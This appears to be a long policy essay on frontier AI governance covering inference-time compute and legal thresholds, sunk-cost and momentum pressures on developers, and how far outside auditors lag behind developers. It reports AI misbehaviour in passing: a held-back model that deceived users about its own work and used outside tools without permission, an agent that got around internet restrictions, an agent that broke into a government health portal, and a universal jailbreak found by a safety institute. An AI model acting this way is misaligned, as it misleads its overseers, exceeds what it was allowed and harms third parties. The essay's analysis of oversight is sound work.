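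Inference-time compute, the computation spent when someone uses a model, can improve results without changing the weights. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 50 will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The user also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if a program can check it or if the task is breaking into a computer, where success is immediately obvious.

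The software around a model, often called scaffolding, can add more capability by letting the model use tools, keep notes and hand parts of a job to copies of itself.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known model to rely heavily on both RL and longer reasoning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a chart OpenAI published with the model, which shows that its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose with both more RL and more computation per question. OpenAI later demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

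### What the gains are worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains in a common unit. They applied an improvement to a model trained with compute C, then estimated C′, the training compute an unimproved model would need to get the same score. The ratio C′/C is the "compute-equivalent gain".

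| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Having the model reason step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26× on school mathematics | about 0.05% | 200× |
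| Generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs | over 100× on programming contests | none | about 1,000× |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, while the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A 5× gain would make it perform like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, but would add at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP to its training compute.

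These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have featured tests on which each technique did especially well. Giving a model a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more pre-training helps with almost everything. The ratio also becomes meaningless on tests where larger models barely do better, and one such estimate, for mathematics, was 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several techniques gives much less than the product of their separate gains.

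RL used to take little compute compared with pre-training, but that is no longer always true. The RL behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, took an estimated 0.2% as much compute as its pre-training. By October 2025, Transformer reported that effective post-training was starting to cost about as much as pre-training. It quoted Epoch AI's researchers as saying that post-training could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year. There is little public evidence about the split between the two since then. But an RL run on that scale is a major project that a developer can postpone, as OpenAI did with its largest RL run in August 2026.

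### The flat stretch in OpenAI's series

OpenAI's models show how far capability can advance without better pre-training. Mowshowitz observed in thezvi that their log-perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI improved its models mostly through later training. METR estimates that, over the same period, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete half the time grew from a few minutes to about six hours. If a government had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity in 2023, it might not have prevented most of that progress.

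The values began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further improvement in OpenAI's next internal model.

Toby Ord's doubt about the shape of the curve matters most here, because a measurement error could have created the flat stretch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code, but OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the later models are better than their scores suggest, and the flat stretch hides some real progress in pre-training. This error could not explain the later fall if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer during that period.

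Measurement error may make the curve exaggerate how little pre-training improved, but other evidence suggests that the flat stretch is at least partly real. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by recent large training runs. GPT-5 also used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

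### The same model with more money or different software

Two sets of results from September 2026 show how much a score can depend on the conditions of the test.

The first comes from a test of unsolved mathematics. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

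Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Successful attempts on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so a test with a $300 limit would have missed all of those solutions.

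More money helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. Eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solved problems, and 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced nothing. Epoch AI warns that these attempts were unsystematic, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the budget and how much from software changes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Those proofs came from an unreleased model, so they aren't evidence of what Astra could have done with a larger budget.

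The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have thought that Astra failed more than a third of the test.

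Better software doesn't always improve a model's performance, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction for software they haven't tried. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models persistent memory, the ability to delegate work and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An earlier study of a similar test had found that these additions made no difference compared with a basic setup.

### What an early approval would miss

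Ord uses a rule of thumb to compare the two ways of spending compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual computation per question, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain. Ord cites research that puts it between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. He also notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra computation adds nothing, though developers have been pushing those plateaus higher.

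The computation used on a single question in this way is small compared with training. In Ord's rough figures, a model of GPT-4's class trains on 10^13 tokens, and an ordinary answer takes 1,000. An answer 10,000 times as long would be only a millionth of the length of the training data. Someone with a few valuable questions can therefore afford much longer answers, even if a company serving millions of users can't.

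*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main legal thresholds do not mention inference. It cites research that lists four ways a developer can stay under a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use more computation for each answer. The last adds nothing to the training total. A regulator could try to count inference too, but Ord points out that this would change what the law regulates. The same weights would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, depending on how much computation each uses.

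Approving a pre-trained model also means approving systems that nobody has built yet. A developer can use the same base model for a chat assistant, a coding agent and a model trained to find security flaws. The developer can also repeat the RL months later with better methods. A base model can improve other models too. Understanding AI cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic withheld Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

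Improvements after the last test are harder to deal with, because outsiders can make some of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best techniques available and acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Even that margin can be too small. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would fail the task, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

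A developer that hosts its own model can keep some control by limiting tools and spending and by monitoring use. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and someone who can fine-tune the weights can remove restrictions built into the model.

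The cost of inference can also help regulators. Ord argues that if a new ability requires 100 times the computation per task, the developer's chips can run only 1% as many tasks on the first day. Stolen weights are also worth less to a thief, who must still pay for the computation. A dangerous ability might therefore be available at first only in small amounts and at a high price, which would leave time to study it. This protects less against harms that need only one success, because a few hundred dollars, though a lot for an answer to an ordinary question, is very little for a break-in at a bank.

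### When inference becomes part of training

A developer can also use inference to train a better model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It began as a network with random weights and no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. DeepMind combined the network with a search program that examined many possible continuations, so the two together played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the combination chose, and repeated the process with the improved network.

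After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was still 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had built into the network's weights much of the skill that originally required heavy computation during play. If this worked as well for language models, limiting computation per question would not contain the gains, because later versions would no longer need the extra computation.

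Ord says it is not at all clear that the method would work outside Go, because Go has an unambiguous winner and many useful tasks have no such test of success. But he warns that developers could use it to make their internal models much stronger without outsiders knowing. He reads the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed. A legal analysis cited by Ansari finds that the Act does cover systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, though regulators have barely worked out what this means in practice.

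Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what would happen if pre-training stopped improving models altogether. More companies could catch up with the leaders, and they would compete through methods that are harder to predict. Regulators could no longer simply watch a few firms with enormous data centers. Caputo suggests requiring more transparency, looking for new bottlenecks such as scarce data or inference chips, and building regulators' expertise. EU law already lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk for its capabilities, whatever its training compute. But Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice, since officials need some way to decide which models to examine.

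### Whether pre-training still sets the limit

The main reply to Ord and Caputo is that pre-training only paused. Transformer argued this in October 2025, treating the chip shortage and the easy gains from reasoning as temporary. The fall in log-perplexity since GPT-5.3 fits that account. In the post accompanying OpenAI's series, Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Caputo allowed for this possibility and thought existing compute rules would keep working if scaling up pre-training remained the main source of progress.

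Pachocki also argues that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that later methods mostly draw them out. Some evidence supports this. Davidson and colleagues found that many improvements work only on sufficiently large models, and small versions of the tool-using model they surveyed struggled to learn to use tools. OpenAI's results on open mathematical problems came only after it switched to a better pre-trained model. With the same $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the Erdős problems while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, although the two models may also differ in their later training.

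Later training doesn't always depend on existing abilities, since AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and had none. Language models may be different, because their RL needs at least occasional successes to reinforce, and pre-training supplies them. Even if Pachocki is right, a regulator would need to know how much more ability could be drawn out of a given base model, and nobody can measure that. In 2023, GPT-4's developers did not know what a model with about the same log-perplexity would be able to do by the end of 2025.

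Pre-training is yielding gains again, which makes a check at that stage more useful because a much better base model raises what every later method can achieve. But we still can't assume that one check is enough. A regulator could extend a compute limit to cover RL. The EU's threshold already refers to the cumulative compute used for training, though Caputo thinks the wording would have to be stretched to cover reasoning models. Extending the limit would capture the largest RL runs, but it would still miss fine-tuning that uses little compute, better software, and a user willing to pay for a few thousand more attempts.

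## Why does it become harder to stop after the money is spent?

Developers can add so much capability late in development that some checks have to come after they have paid for most of the model. A developer might then continue despite a bad test result for three separate reasons. Finishing may be the right decision because little remains to pay. The people in charge may be unwilling to accept that they have wasted money. Or the company may face pressure to continue from staff, deadlines, investors and rivals. The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies.

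### When finishing is the right decision

Suppose a project costs 10 and looks worth 12, and then bad news cuts its value to 8. If the news arrives before work starts, the developer would lose 2 by going ahead, so it cancels. If the news arrives after the developer has spent 7, that money is gone either way. Another 3 buys something worth 8, so the developer gains 5 by finishing. In general, finishing pays whenever

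value of the finished project > total cost − amount already spent

| Already spent | Left to pay | Gain from finishing a project worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 |

A rational developer will stop this project only if it gets the bad news before spending a fifth of the budget, and will otherwise finish it.

The table counts only the developer's own gains and losses. Suppose the finished model would also do harm worth 6 to other people. At the start, the developer would cancel for its own reasons, which would also prevent that harm. Once it has spent 7, finishing gains it 5 but does 6 worth of harm to others. It ought to stop, but it has no financial reason to unless someone makes it pay for the harm. If the harm were only 4, even a regulator who gave everyone's interests equal weight would refuse the project at the start but approve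 it after the 7 was spent, without having learned anything new or made a mistake either time.

Most of the money already spent on an AI model went to chip time that the developer has used up. Future chip time is still a cost, because the developer could use it to serve customers. Under a long contract, the size of that cost depends on customer demand. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that many of its computing payments are due however much capacity it uses. If customers want all that capacity, training still means giving up their business. If demand falls short, the spare chips cost almost nothing extra to use, and nearly any training run looks worth finishing. By signing a long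 contract, a developer can therefore make a run attractive to finish before it begins.

### The sunk-cost fallacy

Now suppose the value of the project falls to 2 after the developer has spent 7. Finishing costs 3 and returns 2, so the developer should stop. A developer who finishes anyway to avoid wasting the 7 commits the sunk-cost fallacy.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested for this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one experiment, people imagined running an airline developing a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just begun selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. When the company had spent 90% of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 people chose to spend the last $1 million. A second group considered spending $1 million to start the same project, and only 10 of 60 agreed. The remaining cost was the same in both versions, so a lower cost of finishing can't explain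 the difference. However, people may have doubted that $1 million could develop a plane from nothing.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which a university theatre sold season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, chosen at random. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about four of the five plays, and those with a discount went to just over three. In the second half, attendance did not differ reliably, which suggests that the effect of a past payment can fade within months.

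Barry Staw studied people who persist with a failing choice, a pattern he called escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had 240 business students play a company executive allocating research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get the first $10 million, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told them how the division had performed and gave them another $20 million to divide between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million, while the others gave it about $9 million. Both groups saw the same results, so the difference came from responsibility for the first decision.

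A meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), pooled the research that followed and found that people tended to persist more when they had already invested more and when the original decision was theirs. But Donald Conlon and Howard Garland had found in 1993 that experiments often mixed up the amount already spent with how close the project was to completion. When they varied these separately, closeness to completion mattered and the amount spent had little effect. Some of what looks like the sunk-cost fallacy may be a wish to finish things, which is sometimes sensible.

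Most of these experiments asked students about imaginary money, but there is some evidence from real companies too. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. The new managers had not made the loans, so they had less reason to defend them.

### Momentum

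The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum for the way large technical systems become harder to steer as they grow. In a 1969 article he described the German chemical company BASF, later part of IG Farben. Its engineers had learned to make ammonia from hydrogen under high pressure, and they applied the same skills and equipment to making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete once oil became cheap, but by then the company had committed people, factories and a large investment to the process. In 1933 it agreed with the Nazi government to expand production in return for a guaranteed price.

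Momentum can build without anyone reasoning badly about past spending. The engineers had good reasons to look for more of the work they knew, and a company with an idle factory has good reasons to seek a market for its output.

A frontier developer faces similar pressures. Its teams have worked towards a release, and its sales staff have planned around the launch date. It also depends on new models for income. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that skips a release has to rely on revenue from older models while its rivals release new ones.

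Anthropic's computing bills add to the pressure. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, an average of $0.9 to $1.2 billion a week. But Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to cover two years of payments at that rate. A delay of a few weeks therefore doesn't threaten its survival. The greater risk is to its growth and to the confidence of investors whose money it will need later.

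### Signs that commitments weaken

The clearest reports of pressure on safety work concern launch dates. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a planned launch. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, whereas a tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI said automation had made its tests quicker.

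Automation could account for some of that reduction, but probably not all of it. Sunk costs are not a good explanation, because a few more weeks of testing cost little compared with building the model. But testing takes time, which matters to a company with a launch date and competitors.

Anthropic's pledge to pause came under a different pressure, from competitors. In its safety policy, Anthropic had said it "will pause training until" safeguards were ready if a model crossed certain capability thresholds. In February 2026 it turned some of its main safety commitments into public goals and made some decisions about delay depend more on what competitors did, according to the *Longitudinal review* by Anthropic Lies, an anonymous site critical of the company. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June Anthropic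 proposed a slowdown on similar terms. It would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

The argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. That may be true, and even the critical site says the change doesn't prove bad faith. But the original pledge was meant for situations where stopping would be expensive, and the new terms allow Anthropic to continue in many of them. Anthropic made the change before it had to choose between stopping and continuing with any model.

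Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that the company understands the incentive. It warned investors that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, as TechCentral.ie reports. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic will give in, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. An earlier draft spent 80 of its 261 pages on risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the final version, Anthropic also acknowledges that pressing on could cost it money, because it may discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the filing.

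### Stops that developers made anyway

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (quoted in thezvi) that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

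OpenAI had spent most of the money by then, but it didn't have to write most of it off, because it planned to keep the base model and put it through more RL. In terms of the earlier example, a developer that had spent 7 on a base model and 2 on later training would have lost only the 2 and some time. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a recent model to sell.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, which makes the case less informative. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. A developer's decision to hold back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people would be more informative.

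Anthropic's Mythos comes closer to that. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The model would have sold well. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* gives its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, as 77.8, against 57.7 for the best rival listed.

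Amodei said the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". R&D World suggests that a chip shortage also influenced the decision, since Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing customers. If so, Anthropic gave up less by waiting than Amodei implies, because it could not have sold Mythos widely anyway. Its sales figures don't show how much it gave up. TechCentral.ie reports that sales grew 145% in the second quarter, when Mythos was mostly off the market, and 45% in the third. Other products drove the second-quarter growth, and nobody knows how much faster sales would have grown with Mythos.

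Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had previously held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had released anything.

The table compares these cases with Anthropic's delay to pre-training at the end of 2026.

| What stopped | What the developer gave up | What it kept | Its position at the time |
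|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the first Claude | About six months, and the chance to be first | The finished model | New company with no product on sale |
| General release of Mythos | About four months of wider sales | The model, and sales to partners | Ahead on most published tests |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Some RL work and an October launch | The base model | Behind Anthropic, by thezvi's account |
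| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | All its existing products | Ahead, by thezvi's account |

A lead over rivals may explain Anthropic's two delays in 2026, since a company that is ahead can lose a few weeks without falling behind. It can't explain OpenAI's decision to stop, which Anthropic's strong position should have discouraged. OpenAI also lost little by stopping, because it could soon try again with the same base model. Public scrutiny may have mattered too, since the company had paused other training only days earlier after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

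Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading in November. The model Anthropic later delayed would not have brought in revenue for months. The stops have also become shorter, from six months to between four and six weeks, but three cases of different kinds are too few to show a trend.

In all four cases the developer kept the most expensive thing it had already paid for. These companies have been willing to postpone a release or redo part of the training. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have finished a base model that customers would want and then given it up permanently because it was dangerous. Other industries have abandoned large finished projects, including the Shoreham nuclear reactor in New York State, so it is possible.

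Sunk-cost reasoning could influence these companies' decisions without outsiders being able to detect it. Outsiders would need to know what a model was worth and how much more it would cost, and developers publish neither. The public evidence fits momentum better than sunk-cost reasoning, particularly the effect of launch dates and rivals.

### Which remedy fits which cause

The best remedy for the sunk-cost fallacy is to let someone who did not start the project decide whether to continue it. Staw's experiment and the study of California banks both support this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers of training runs. The research lead is probably the worst placed of the three to abandon a run. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers.

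It also helps to set the standard for stopping before the work begins. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people escalated less when they had set a minimum target in advance and would have to change course if they missed it. The same approach can help counter the pressure of a launch date, because a manager who wants to proceed has to explain why the agreed standard no longer applies. It works badly if the company can quietly change the standard. When Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment from its 2023 policy, it did not explicitly mention this in its main list of policy changes. Obsolete found the explanation in a marked-up document linked from that page.

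Neither remedy deals with rivals. Anthropic has a trust that will elect most of its board. The trust's shares carry no right to profits, so its members are more independent than the company's managers. Thezvi notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Even if they couldn't, an independent director would still have to consider that a competitor might continue if Anthropic stopped. Only a rule that also binds competitors removes that concern. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

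When finishing really is worthwhile for the developer, an independent decision-maker with fixed standards may also choose to finish. Legal liability can help by making the developer count harm to others, and Amodei wants any new law to leave existing liability intact. But courts usually act after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. The surest remedy is a check before the large spending, which in the example means before the developer has spent a fifth of the budget. For a frontier model, the check has to come before pre-training or early in it, when forecasts of the model's capabilities are still poor.

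## How much less do outside overseers know than developers at each stage?

An overseer is any outside party meant to judge a developer's decisions, such as a regulator, auditor or evaluator. At every stage it knows less about a model than the developer does. Both learn more as development goes on, but some facts reach the overseer only after weeks or months, and others never do. The gap is small when the developer buys chips, since neither side has a model to examine yet, and it widens once training begins.

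| Stage | What the developer knows | What an outsider can observe unaided | What disclosure or access would add | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquisition | Its chip orders, contracts and training plans | Construction sites, permits, power and cooling equipment | Which training runs the company plans | Sites are visible before they open, but plans may stay private |
| Pre-training | The loss each day, the data and the forecasts | Almost nothing, including whether a run has begun | Start date, compute used, checkpoints and data | Usually months, and some of it never |
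| Post-training | How the model behaves in training, and any incidents that monitoring catches | Nothing, unless the model reaches someone else's computers | Training records and monitoring alerts | 12 weeks in one case from 2026 |
| Testing and internal use | Test scores, staff experience and usage logs | Nothing, unless the developer invites outside testers | Unreleased models, safety cases and interviews | One to four months for three Anthropic models |
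| External release | How all customers use the model, and its exact safeguards | The model's answers and the developer's published reports | Usage data and the final safeguard settings | Days for obvious abilities, much longer for misuse |

These delays are rough estimates, and two are each based on a single case. Outside overseers still know less than developers after a model is released. OpenAI's public documents for o3 and o4-mini name broad sources of training data, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* finds them unclear about how the company acquired the data.

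### How long the news takes

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account, the agent ran instructions on the server through a public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems did not detect the breach.

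OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI itself didn't know for about the first 58 days, so a duty to report incidents immediately could have shortened the delay by at most the other 26. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 58 days. OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

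The delay continued inside the government, which shows that an overseer that wants early warnings also needs someone ready to act on them. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency concerned, read the message on September 11, alerted the national cybersecurity agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the prime minister's office heard only on the weekend before he announced the breach.

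The lag can hide whole models as well as incidents. According to The Indian Express, METR's November 5 report on Anthropic revealed three unreleased models, the first finished training in July and the last by October. Outsiders learned of the July model more than three months after it was finished, and only because Anthropic had given METR access. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

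### Why developers may not volunteer bad news

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and has different interests. Here the principal is the public, or a regulator acting for it, and the agent is the developer.

In theory, outsiders can infer from a developer's silence that its model is dangerous. Suppose four developers have models with a 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and each could prove its figure. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume each model has the average risk, 4%. The three safest developers then gain by publishing, and outsiders can work out that the fourth has the most dangerous model.

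This reasoning fails if outsiders don't know that there is anything to publish. To them, a developer that has found a fault and kept quiet looks the same as one that never checked for faults. The reasoning also fails if publishing proof of safety would harm the developer, for example by revealing trade secrets. Even a developer with good news may then say nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one with bad news. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that an audit can expose poor risk management and lead to legal liability, so developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

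Overseers have their own incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) cites the Collingridge dilemma as a reason governments must act while they know little about AI. It models a market in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. In the model, some companies act safely only if they see that their regulator is good at detecting unsafe work.

A simplified version, in which every company is of this kind and good detection costs a regulator 1, shows why it matters how the government pays. If the government pays only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator with good detection deters its companies from unsafe work, catches nobody and loses 1. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and the companies stop being safe. Suppose the government instead pays g to every regulator except those it finds to have missed unsafe work. Good detection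 then earns g − 1 and poor detection earns nothing, so investing is profitable whenever g is more than 1. The weakness is that the government must eventually discover what the regulators missed.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues classify access by what the auditor can examine. The table separates staff interviews from written records because people can explain things records leave out.

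| Access | What the overseer can do | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send the model inputs and read its outputs | That the model has the abilities and faults it displayed, but not that it lacks others |
| Model internals (white-box) | Study the weights and internal activity, use them to design attacks, and retrain the model | How the model behaves under much stronger attack, and whether a little retraining brings out hidden abilities |
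| Training records (outside-the-box) | Read code, data, logs and the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the developer knew and responded |
| Staff | Interview the people who trained and tested the model | How the company really makes decisions, and which questions to ask next |

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries only let it collect examples, but access to the internals lets it test whether the model's internal activity reveals which party the user supports. Casper and colleagues argue that finding no such sign is stronger evidence that the model will reliably avoid this kind of flattery, though they acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

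*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the necessary minimum because they test the actual system, work on any design and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since training records can't replace a test of what the model does.

But the results of testing a model through queries apply only to the version tested. The UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the released version was secure.

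Written answers and internal documents can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. After reviewing non-public material, METR (2026) judged in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

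Auditors need more time to reach greater confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes from a few weeks to a few months and relies mostly on queries. The next takes at least several months and adds internal documents, records of how the company uses its chips, and interviews across the company. The top two require years of continuous oversight, and the highest is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither of the top two feasible yet. The lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

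They also warn that an auditor can assess a company's best-known model correctly but miss a riskier one used internally. Auditors therefore need an account of all the company's computing, because they may not otherwise know that a training run or internal deployment exists.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these evaluators would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

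Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that such a small team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

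OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run, a narrower study than the one it proposed.
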